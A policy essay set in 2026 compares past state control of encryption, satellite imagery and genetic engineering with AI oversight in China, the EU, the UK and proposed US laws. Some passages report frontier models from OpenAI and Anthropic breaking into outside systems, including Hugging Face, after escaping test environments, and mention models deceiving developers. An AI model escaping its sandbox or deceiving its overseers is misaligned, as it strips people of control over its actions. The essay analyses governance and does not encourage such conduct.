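Official attempts at control did little better. In 1978 the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a Wisconsin computer scientist, but withdrew it within months after protests. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce 1984) recounts that Justice Department lawyers concluded the government could not constitutionally use export rules to stop private scientists from disclosing their own ideas. The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then sought a law like the Atomic Energy Act. His bill was "dead on arrival", according to an internal NSA history quoted in Corrigan-Gibbs (2014).

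Inman settled for voluntary review. A study group of academics and the NSA's general counsel worked out the terms. Davida dissented because he feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA when they sent them to a journal, and the agency would explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, three chosen by the president's science adviser and two by the NSA's director. Authors did not have to take part or accept the result.

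The NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers is the closest precedent for voluntary testing of AI models before release. By 1982 the agency had handled about 46 papers and raised security concerns about two, and it resolved those concerns with the authors. It still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. Wallerstein thought the system suited cryptography because the field had a few dozen researchers and produced fewer than 100 papers a year, few papers posed problems, and the NSA understood the work.

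Frontier AI also has few developers, and the NSA has some of the relevant expertise. But the 2026 framework covers only models that have already passed a threshold for dangerous cyber capability, so officials should expect problems more often than in two cases out of 46. Cryptographers were promised an appeal, which Executive Order 14409 doesn't offer.

By 1984 Pierce considered the voluntary system a failure because most researchers ignored it. He reported that the NSA had threatened to enforce restrictive laws if researchers didn't cooperate. In August 1982 officials threatened export penalties to force more than 100 unclassified papers out of an optics conference in San Diego. Pierce found that earlier voluntary censorship had worked fairly well in the Second World War, when the government issued a narrow list of military subjects to avoid, but that a 1954 program to stop businesses from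 sending unclassified strategic data abroad had largely failed.

Another weakness was that anyone with a copy of a withheld paper could distribute it, as happened in 1989. Xerox said the NSA had asked it not to publish a paper on fast encryption by Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's former students. The agency said it had no record of reviewing the paper. Merkle and his employer held it back, but one of his reviewers passed a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant, who sent it to more than 8,000 sites around the world. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) reports that Gilmore faced no criminal charges.

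The NSA said at the time that it approved about 93 percent of the papers it received. *The NSA Papers* (Abernathy, 1992) contains written answers from that year in which the agency also said it approved over 90 percent of the cryptographic exports that the State Department referred to it. Neither figure counts papers that researchers never submitted or products that companies never tried to export, so both could make the controls look milder than they were. Approval rates for AI models would likewise leave out models that companies never submitted.

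Inman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that the review system lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" because uses for cryptography had multiplied. The NSA kept some influence through research grants and technical standards. In the 1970s it had wanted IBM to shorten the key of a new encryption standard from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Banks came to use the standard widely. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an attacker trying every 56-bit key had 1/256 as many to try as with 64 bits.

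In April 1993 the White House tried to shape the encryption market with what it called "a voluntary program" (ACM, 1994). Its Clipper chip would encrypt telephone calls, but two federal agencies would each hold half of a key that could unlock them, and police with legal authority could obtain both halves. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the encryption and block the government's access. Few private customers bought the chip, and foreign customers had little reason to want a phone that the US government could tap, and the government eventually gave up on the program.

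### Bernstein and the end of most encryption controls

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student at Berkeley. The State Department told him he needed a license to publish the program or his paper describing the method. He sued in 1995, and the department then dropped its claim over the paper. In December 1996 President Clinton moved nonmilitary encryption to the Commerce Department, which imposed its own new controls, set out in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996).

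In May 1999 an appeals court ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. The majority held that source code, which people write and read, can be protected expression. They objected that officials had "boundless discretion" to refuse a license. Commerce had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline, and applicants couldn't ask a court to review the final decision (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999)).

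The court withdrew the ruling that September to rehear the case, and the government changed the rules before the rehearing. In 2003 a judge found that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The litigation put pressure on officials but never produced a lasting appellate ruling against encryption controls.

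Commercial pressure was at least as important. American companies wanted to sell secure software abroad, and they worried that the European Union would let its own companies export more freely. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies sell encryption of any strength to private customers in most countries after a technical review. They could ship 30 days after filing a complete request unless officials told them otherwise. People who published open-source code only had to tell the government where to find it. Sales to foreign governments still needed a license, except for widely available retail products, and seven countries stayed under tighter restrictions.

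In October 2000 officials dropped the 30-day wait for the European Union and eight other countries. So the government could still inspect many products but had given up its veto over most private sales. That is close to what supporters of light-touch AI oversight want, but the government reached it by loosening an existing licensing system rather than by resisting pressure to create one.

### Satellite imagery

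An international treaty requires governments to authorize and supervise private activity in space, so the United States had to oversee private imaging satellites. A 1992 law let the Commerce Department license them. Licenses could limit image sharpness and require operators to stop taking or selling pictures of certain places on officials' orders, a power called shutter control.

When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, the Pentagon's mapping agency paid Space Imaging about $1.9 million a month for exclusive rights to its satellite pictures of the country. The agency let the arrangement lapse after about two months. The purchase kept the pictures from everyone else without a court fight over press freedom, but it worked only because one American company had the sharpest commercial images.

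That advantage disappeared. NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) counts about 29 foreign systems in 2006 and more than 250 others that had since begun operating or were planned. American licenses barred radar images finer than half a meter, while some foreign competitors sold images at 0.24 meters, which show about four times as much detail in the same area. NOAA, the Commerce Department agency that issues the licenses, acknowledged that strict American rules had arguably driven some operators overseas.

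In 2019 Commerce proposed to sort satellites by the risk they posed to national security. Companies objected that nearly all of them would count as high-risk. The final rule sorts satellites by whether somebody else already offers substantially the same images:

- Tier 1: Foreign or other unlicensed sources offer them. The operator faces only minimal conditions and no shutter control.
- Tier 2: Only American licensees offer them. The operator must obey shutter control.
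- Tier 3: Nobody else offers them. Officials can also add temporary conditions for a year, with two possible one-year extensions. Anything longer needs a request from the secretary of defense or state.

A satellite moves down a tier when foreign competitors catch up. The new rule also cut the time for reviewing an application from 120 days to 60, SpaceNews reported.

Officials loosened control of the images because the restrictions had stopped working, even though the danger remained. NOAA argued that restricting American companies couldn't prevent the harm if foreign companies sold the same images, so the military would have to hide or move what it wanted to protect.

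### Genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumor virus might escape from a laboratory and cause cancer. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues around the world to suspend the riskiest experiments, and they did. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the estimated risk, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria weakened so that they couldn't survive outside the lab.

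The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned these principles into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines bound only institutions that took federal research money, and the main penalty was losing it. Companies could legally ignore them, though many said they would comply. Members of Congress introduced bills to cover everyone, but none passed. Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* treats the guidelines as the moment when biologists lost their freedom from government control, as physicists had at Los Alamos, but these limits mean the comparison goes too far.

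NIH began loosening the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no federal approval. The feared accidents had not happened, and researchers had also tested the danger directly. In one experiment, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumor virus into bacteria and found it far less infectious than the virus itself. Commercial benefits were also appearing, such as human insulin made by engineered bacteria, which regulators approved in 1982.

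The government later tightened its control over dangerous pathogens. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress required laboratories holding certain pathogens to register with the government and screen the people who handled them. These rules covered private laboratories as well as federally funded ones.

In 2011 two research teams made a form of bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Nobody had fallen ill, but federal advisers asked journals to withhold the details. The advisers later mostly relented, and officials added new reviews for such research. In 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu at federal laboratories, the government paused funding for some experiments that could make flu and certain coronaviruses more dangerous. It lifted that pause in 2017 and ordered another in May 2025 that covered a wider range of dangerous pathogen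 research.

### Which of these conditions hold for frontier AI

Foreign substitutes exist for many AI uses, because anyone can download capable Chinese models, but not for every new capability. If officials applied the satellite rule to AI, a model no better than a downloadable Chinese one would fall into Tier 1. Mythos would have been in Tier 3 in April 2026, when it had no public equal. But AI capabilities are growing so fast that even a one-year restriction would be long, so a rule of this kind would need restrictions that expire within months.

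Commercial demand is stronger for AI than it was for encryption in the 1970s, when Inman thought the only private buyers were drug dealers. Hellman argued that weak commercial encryption threatened national security, because businesses would depend on computers they couldn't protect. Inman eventually shared that concern. The same argument applies to models that find software flaws, since defenders need these models to patch their systems. It supports early access for defenders more clearly than immediate access for everyone.

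AI has much stronger physical choke points than encryption did. Encryption methods fit in a short paper, and the inventors of RSA received 7,000 mailed requests for theirs. Frontier training still depends on scarce chips, although finished models are easier to steal. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no developer's security could be expected to stop cybercrime gangs or malicious insiders. Officials could therefore keep some control over training even if they lost control of particular models, an option they didn't have with encryption.

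Courts may help AI companies less than they helped cryptographers. If officials turned the voluntary review of models into a license with secret standards, a company could argue, as in Bernstein's case, that the officials had boundless discretion. But the appeals court withdrew its opinion in that case, and the opinion concerned code that people can read. The trial court's earlier ruling is still the leading free-speech case on encryption, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States*, but it doesn't bind other courts.

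Of the conditions for loosening control, the absence of harm fits AI worst. After the intrusions and AI-assisted attacks of 2026, officials couldn't point to a clean record as NIH could, although none of the incidents had caused a catastrophe.

Even a record without accidents would be less reassuring in AI. If laboratories run 10,000 similar experiments without an accident, they can be about 95 percent confident that the accident rate is below 3 in 10,000. AI companies release far fewer frontier models, and each can do things that earlier ones couldn't, so one safe release is weak evidence that the next will be safe.

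### How much a few chosen cases can show

These comparisons cover six technologies, including nuclear technology, radio and military aircraft. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and six cases can cover at most six of those combinations, so several explanations will fit equally well. The cases also come from one country and are well known because officials fought over them. Technologies that governments quietly left alone might suggest that takeovers are rare, while secret programs might suggest that they are common.

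The collapse of the Soviet Union, which is not one of the five conditions, may also explain the results. Controls on encryption and satellite imagery loosened afterward, when American officials had less reason to fear a rival. Frontier AI is developing during intense competition with China, so the same commercial pressure might have less effect.

Whether the state loosened control also depends on which decision one examines. The NSA failed to control what cryptographers published but still influenced the encryption that banks used. Rules on genetic engineering loosened for most laboratories but tightened for those working with the deadliest pathogens. AI rules could split in a similar way, with few limits on ordinary models and strict ones on those that are best at hacking or biology.

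The cases only partly support the idea that control tightens or loosens in response to evidence of harm more than to capability. Genetic engineering became vastly more powerful while its rules loosened, and some of the toughest later rules followed deaths or accidents. Inman also said the damage from public cryptography was smaller than he had feared, because few people outside governments used it at first. But the bird flu experiments led to new reviews before anyone was hurt, and the NSA tried to restrict cryptography because of what the technology might do. In the satellite case, officials gave up control even though they still expected harm.

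A better reading is that a new capability can be enough to start controls, while evidence of harm affects how long they last and whether Congress writes them into law. Foreign competition can end controls even if the danger remains. The brief restriction on Fable 5 fits the first part of this pattern, because officials imposed it without citing any attack.

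## Do China, the European Union and the United Kingdom leave companies in charge?

The United Kingdom leaves AI companies in charge of their models and tests them by agreement with the companies. The European Union also lets companies decide when to release a model, but it requires them by law to manage the risks, and since August 2026 its officials have been able to order a model off the market. In China, companies choose what to train but need official approval before they offer a chatbot to the public.

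| Decision | China | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to train | Company, though officials influence its supply of chips | Company, which must notify officials about the largest models | Company |
| Internal use | Company | Company, with disputed legal duties | Company |
| Public release | Officials must approve public services first | Company, but officials can restrict or withdraw a model | Company |
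| Place on the ladder of control | Power to block releases, and some power to direct computing capacity | Mandatory testing, and a power to block that officials have not yet used | Voluntary testing |

### China

Chinese officials could block public AI services before models became good at hacking. Since August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The company must test its model's answers using a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of questions it is not supposed to answer.

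These assessments deal mainly with political content, discrimination, and violations of commercial and personal rights. A model could pass them and still be dangerously good at finding software flaws. The registration rules also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so a developer could let its own staff use a model as capable as Mythos without registering it.

China has similar rules for the algorithms that recommend posts and videos. By October 2025 officials had approved thousands of filings under them, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Companies that break the rules risk fines, suspension of their business and, in the worst case, criminal charges.

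Chinese officials also influence companies through party channels, government purchasing and small shareholdings. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint a director. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips.

China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, coordinates a national network of computing centers. In July 2026 its spokesman, Jiang Yi, cited an estimate that the network would bring 4 trillion yuan (more than $500 billion) in new direct investment by 2030. He warned against a disorderly rush to build it, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI Law*.

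The Cairo Review calls this approach "state steering" and argues that it makes formal seizure less necessary. A government that influences a company's chips, data, customers and permission to operate can usually get what it wants without replacing the owners. Besides the risk of losing engineers, seizure could weaken the competition among private firms on which Chinese AI depends. The Cairo Review expects Beijing to consider harder measures under five conditions:

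1. One company or model becomes indispensable, and the company resists official guidance, especially on military or security uses.
2. A model causes a major safety or political incident, such as a serious cyberattack or widespread unrest.
3. China faces war or an acute crisis, for instance over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten its access to computing.
4. American or allied developers cross a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms whose interests differ from the state's.
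5. Companies use foreign computing centers or foreign investment in ways that weaken Beijing's control over computing.

Even then, it predicts that officials would begin with tighter licensing, compulsory access to models and control over who gets computing capacity. These are one analyst's predictions, not Chinese policy. The announcement of Mythos was a partial test of them, because it came close to meeting the condition about an American breakthrough. Beijing has not publicly taken over any Chinese AI company since.

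On November 3, planning agency official Wang Ruomeng said that China would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026). These standards could matter a great deal if they cover training and internal use, which the registration rules don't cover.

Officials have made similar promises before. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reported in May that the cabinet planned to accelerate a comprehensive law, and Jiang repeated the promise in July. But according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, the government has published no official draft. China has moved faster on technical standards. It had nearly 200 key AI standards by August, Yan (2026) reported in *China has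 formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*.

Later in November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026). Qing Yuan warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and argued that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that people did not intend and might even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the warning on November 27 in *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026).

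A warning like this in a party journal makes stricter controls easier to justify. But Qing Yuan blamed slow, fragmented international rules and rivalry between countries, not private ownership. Wang had also said that no single company or country could solve the problem of AI safety, according to East Money's *AI Safety Challenges Require All Countries to Respond Together* (2026).

China extended its controls as AI advanced, from recommendation algorithms in 2022 to chatbots in 2023. But the Communist Party controlled public information long before frontier AI existed, so growing capabilities are only part of the reason.

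### The European Union

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act included no specific duties for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added such duties after ChatGPT appeared. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace them with codes of conduct, partly to protect European developers such as France's Mistral, but the 2024 law still included binding duties.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the 2023 US order. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It must also:

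- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware behind it from intruders.

Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model and require access to it, including its source code. If an evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern about systemic risk, the Commission can order the company to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's availability or require the company to withdraw it.

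The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €40 billion could owe €1.2 billion.

The Commission's new powers go beyond light-touch oversight on paper, because officials can overrule a company's board. But companies launch models without asking permission, and the Commission has to build a case before it can intervene. Lawmakers had set the August date two years earlier, so the powers were not a response to Mythos or the incidents of 2026.

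The first enforcement case concerns the break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said its first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

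On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the main legal question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market, and some lawyers think this exemption applies here. Bloomberg's sources thought the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

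Both sides can find support in the Act. The duty to assess risk expressly covers risks from a model's development, which would mean little if development were always exempt, and the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside a laboratory or simulation, and these companies had intended to run simulations.

Which models escaped may also matter. *Who Will Take the Blame If AI Gets Out of Control?* (Zhong, 2026) reports that the Hugging Face break-in involved GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship, and a stronger unreleased model. If OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol in Europe, the company would have a harder time arguing that the test came before the model reached the market.

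If the lawyers are right, European law doesn't cover models that a company hasn't yet released, and neither do American release reviews. The Commission is also slow. OpenAI disclosed its break-in in July, and officials were still reading its answers in December. By contrast, the US Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 three days after its launch.

### The United Kingdom

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the government's science and technology department and has no power to regulate. The government created it in November 2023, when leading companies agreed at a summit at Bletchley Park to let governments test their models before release. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when ministers renamed it to emphasize threats such as cyberattacks and crime.

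Each company decides how much access to give AISI, which usually tests a model through an online interface and doesn't hold the weights. Some developers have provided versions without the usual safeguards, so that testers can measure what a model would do for an attacker who had bypassed those safeguards. AISI designs its own experiments, including the one in which it gave Mythos 5 access to the internet.

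A company can also release a model to the public before giving AISI access to it, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. Sixty British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its safety commitments, but the government had no legal power to delay the release or fine the company.

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. It won the election but postponed the bill, and Parliament has passed no such law. Ministers can block the sale of an AI company on national security grounds, but that power doesn't let them decide which models the company releases.

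Britain has stayed with voluntary testing even as its own testers watched capabilities grow. This suggests that better information alone does not lead a government to take control. But British ministers also have less to take control of, since Google DeepMind, though based in London, has an American parent company.

Britain's access to American models also depends on the US government. As worded, the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shut out AISI's British testers too.

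### How Washington and Beijing interpret each other's controls

The US and Chinese governments may each see the other's closer ties with AI companies as militarization. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the presence of Anthropic engineers at the NSA, as proof that the US government would not let a company's values override national security. They could also point to the former NSA director on OpenAI's board.

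American analysts often assume that Chinese AI companies are effectively nationalized. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services. The Cairo Review found no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved in military work, although secrecy would make such evidence hard to find.

These suspicions could make a safety measure seem like a threat. If the US government stationed inspectors at an AI company to prevent theft of its model weights, Chinese officials couldn't see what the inspectors did. They might assume the company was building weapons and bring Chinese developers closer to the army. American officials could then cite that response as a reason for more control at home.

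Chinese commentary in 2026 partly fits this account. Qing Yuan complained that certain countries treat too much of AI as a security matter, and argued that their export controls had damaged the trust needed to cooperate on military AI. But Zhou (2026), in *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, saw disarray in Washington as well as tighter control, noting that the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a risk even as US forces reportedly used generative AI to select targets in operations against Iran.

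Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, has suggested an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency that could include China. The Cairo Review supports the idea and proposes a narrow agenda, including incident reporting and advance notice of models with dangerous cyber or biological abilities. It expects talks between the US and China to achieve little beyond crisis management, because the US fears giving away technology and China suspects that safety rules are meant to contain it.

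### Whether US controls help Chinese models

Foreign customers who fear another US shutdown can turn to capable Chinese open-weight models. Zhou reports that Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, ranked fourth among 189 models in one independent comparison. Another Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.3, beat Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity test. These models can cost users a small fraction of what comparable American ones do.

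The planning agency said in July that worldwide downloads of Chinese models had passed 10 billion, according to TMTPost's *Planning Agency Will Speed Up the AI Law*. That doesn't mean billions of users, because one company's software can download the same model many times.

Open weights don't make a customer fully independent either. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, so most customers would have to rent computers from a cloud company that could cut them off.

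Customers would also depend on Beijing for later versions. Beijing now encourages open models. Its July cooperation plan, reproduced in Yicai's *The Latest on AI from the National Development and Reform Commission* (2026), includes computing services for developing countries. But The Cairo Review lists restricting overseas access as one step Beijing might take in a crisis.

No public data show that customers switched because of the Fable 5 shutdown. Zhou writes that Europe is adopting Chinese open models, among others, to rely less on American suppliers, but the Chinese models' low prices would attract buyers anyway.

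### What the comparison says about the United States

China's government has far more power over private companies than Washington does and worries about an American lead in AI, yet it leaves AI developers in private hands. This weakens the claim that a state will nationalize a technology once it becomes strategic. It isn't evidence that light-touch oversight can last, because Chinese AI companies have never had that much freedom.

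The European Union's example shows that a government can impose binding safety duties on AI companies without running them, and the leading American developers still sell there. But we can't infer from it how the US government would treat a model it wanted for its military or intelligence agencies, because the AI Act excludes military and national security uses and the EU could not take over a company in California.

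European and British restraint is also weak evidence of how those governments would treat a frontier developer of their own. France defended Mistral, which suggests that they might protect a promising domestic company from regulation while hoping it would catch up. They might be less lenient if the company took the lead and built a model like Mythos.

Only the US and Chinese governments can reach most of the staff, offices and model weights of leading developers. Two countries with such different political systems are too few to show what governments usually do.

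## Which laws would strengthen oversight and leave companies privately run?

Every measure short of government ownership would leave frontier developers in private hands. Disclosure laws and compulsory testing would also leave each release decision with the company. The three strongest bills before the US Congress in December 2026 would each let officials block a dangerous model. Oversight under those bills would no longer be light-touch, though executives would still run the companies.

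### Disclosure laws and the fight over preemption

SB 53, California's main law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026. A company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when it releases a new one. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. About every three months, these larger companies must send state emergency officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

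New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes duties similar to those in California's law. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California usually allows 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

These laws are easy to follow because leading developers already publish much of what they require. But the definition of an incident limits what officials learn. In California, a company that loses control of a model has to report it only if someone dies or is injured, or if the episode fits another category of critical incident, such as a model deceiving its developer. The break-ins during tests in 2026 hurt nobody, so the law probably didn't cover most of them. A federal draft from June 2026 would have dropped the requirement of actual harm, according to FPF's *Frontier AI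 Goes Federal*.

SB 53 is a compromise that relies on disclosure. It replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, SB 1047 would have prohibited companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and would have created a state board to oversee them.

Congress can override state laws, which lawyers call preemption. Companies want one set of rules, and supporters of preemption warn that states could create fifty different ones. Opponents fear that Congress will replace working state laws with something weaker. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Republicans tried again to preempt state AI laws in November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. In December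 Trump ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, and LawAI reports that the announcement of Mythos helped persuade Trahan. The leaders of the House Democrats' Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected the draft the same day, writing in their *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that it did not "meet the enormity of the moment".

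In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a successor bill, the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption. By December, none of the three leading bills would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

Disclosure gives officials some warning, so it should make a panicked takeover slightly less likely. It could also lead to stricter laws. On December 7, 2026, California lawmakers introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The incidents of 2026 probably did more to prompt the package than companies' disclosures under SB 53.

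### Regulating companies instead of models

Most frontier AI laws apply to a company once it trains a large enough model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) instead proposes covering companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. Its main example is o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, yet it beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding because it spent longer working through each question.

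Training compute is also hard to count, which makes it harder to audit than spending. Regulators would have to decide whether to include failed training runs and the computing used to generate artificial training data. If a covered model invents a more efficient design, they would also have to decide whether a new model built to that design is covered. Two states could decide differently, and companies could arrange their accounts to stay just below the threshold.

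A company-level rule can also cover things that model tests don't measure, such as how a developer protects its research secrets or watches for sabotage by its staff. The rule alone doesn't move any decision to the state, because Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open which duties would follow. But once a law covers the whole company, lawmakers can easily add duties about internal use or research.

The weakness is that a small company could build a dangerous model cheaply, so lawmakers have combined the two approaches. The July version of FRONTIER covered every developer that passed 10²⁶ operations, but its heavier duties began at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

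### Private overseers in exchange for legal protection

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that the government authorize private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary. If a customer misused a certified developer's model and hurt someone, the victim could not sue the developer under tort law, which covers civil claims for injuries. Several private bodies would compete on cost and methods, with safeguards to keep them from lowering their standards to compete.

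Ball thinks that a central regulator would adapt too slowly and that private bodies could try different approaches at the same time. The state would authorize the overseers, but officials would not decide whether a company can release a model.

Developers will accept the offer only if they expect certification to cost less than the lawsuits it prevents. If certification costs $100 million a year, a developer that expects to pay $300 million a year over customers' misuse will join, but one that expects to pay only $20 million because courts rarely blame developers will stay out. The system therefore works best where liability is already strict. Victims bear part of the cost, since the customer who harmed them may be anonymous or bankrupt.

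Ball's protection wouldn't necessarily cover a model that breaks into another company's systems by itself, because no customer has misused it. The SAFE AI Act, one of the three bills in Congress, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A law could therefore protect developers from claims over customers' misuse while holding them liable for what their models do on their own.

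Private oversight does little to prepare the government to take over AI companies, because most of the expertise stays outside government. In a crisis, though, officials would have to trust overseers they hadn't trained or use blunt powers such as export controls.

### Supervision

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills defines supervision as giving officials access to information and discretion to act on it. Under the proposal, Congress would prohibit companies from training models above some threshold unless they accepted supervision. Officials could then read internal documents, interview employees and observe meetings. They might begin by spreading good safety practices from one company to another, and later delay a release or, in an extreme case, revoke a license.

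This form of supervision would give officials some power to block, the fourth rung of the ladder of control. A law could instead give them the same access without the power to delay. Either version would also cover models that companies use internally.

Wills points to banking, aviation, nuclear power and drugs, where supervision is well established even though companies know more than their regulators. Supervision in these industries can still fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, supervisors had 31 open findings against it but hadn't forced it to fix the problems in time. The Federal Aviation Administration relied too heavily on Boeing, letting its employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

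Wills acknowledges that supervisors might become too deferential, especially when the companies they oversee could hire them at much higher salaries. Supervisors might also expand their role, act arbitrarily or become a target for spies who want the companies' secrets. AI companies are easier to supervise than banks in one respect, because there are only a few frontier developers and a small team could follow all of them closely.

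Supervision can both lower and raise the chance of a government takeover. Officials who know a company well can order a narrow fix instead of shutting it down, but supervision would also give them some of the knowledge they now lack to run the company themselves.

### Compulsory tests without a veto

OpenAI publicly supported licensing in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2, 2026) proposes a milder requirement. Once CAISI had enough expertise, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

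Under OpenAI's proposal, the government would decide whether a test takes place, but the company would still control release. That would put light-touch oversight into law. OpenAI also wants certified outside assessors to periodically review companies, including how they use powerful models internally and their progress toward AI that improves itself. In return, Congress would preempt state laws on the same risks.

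*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique with the same title from the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that the requirement binds only as far as CAISI has the capacity to carry it out. As a hypothetical example, suppose five developers each release a covered model every two months, for a total of 30 models a year. If CAISI has two teams and each needs a month per model, it can finish 24 evaluations a year. Companies could release the other six models, a fifth of the total, without a completed review. If the number of models doubled to 60 and CAISI still had two teams, 36 models, or 60 percent, could be released without one.

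Companies would then benefit from an understaffed CAISI. If the rule instead prohibited release until CAISI finished, companies would have a reason to lobby for a larger CAISI budget, but a slow agency could delay useful products for months. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission spends roughly nine times as much.

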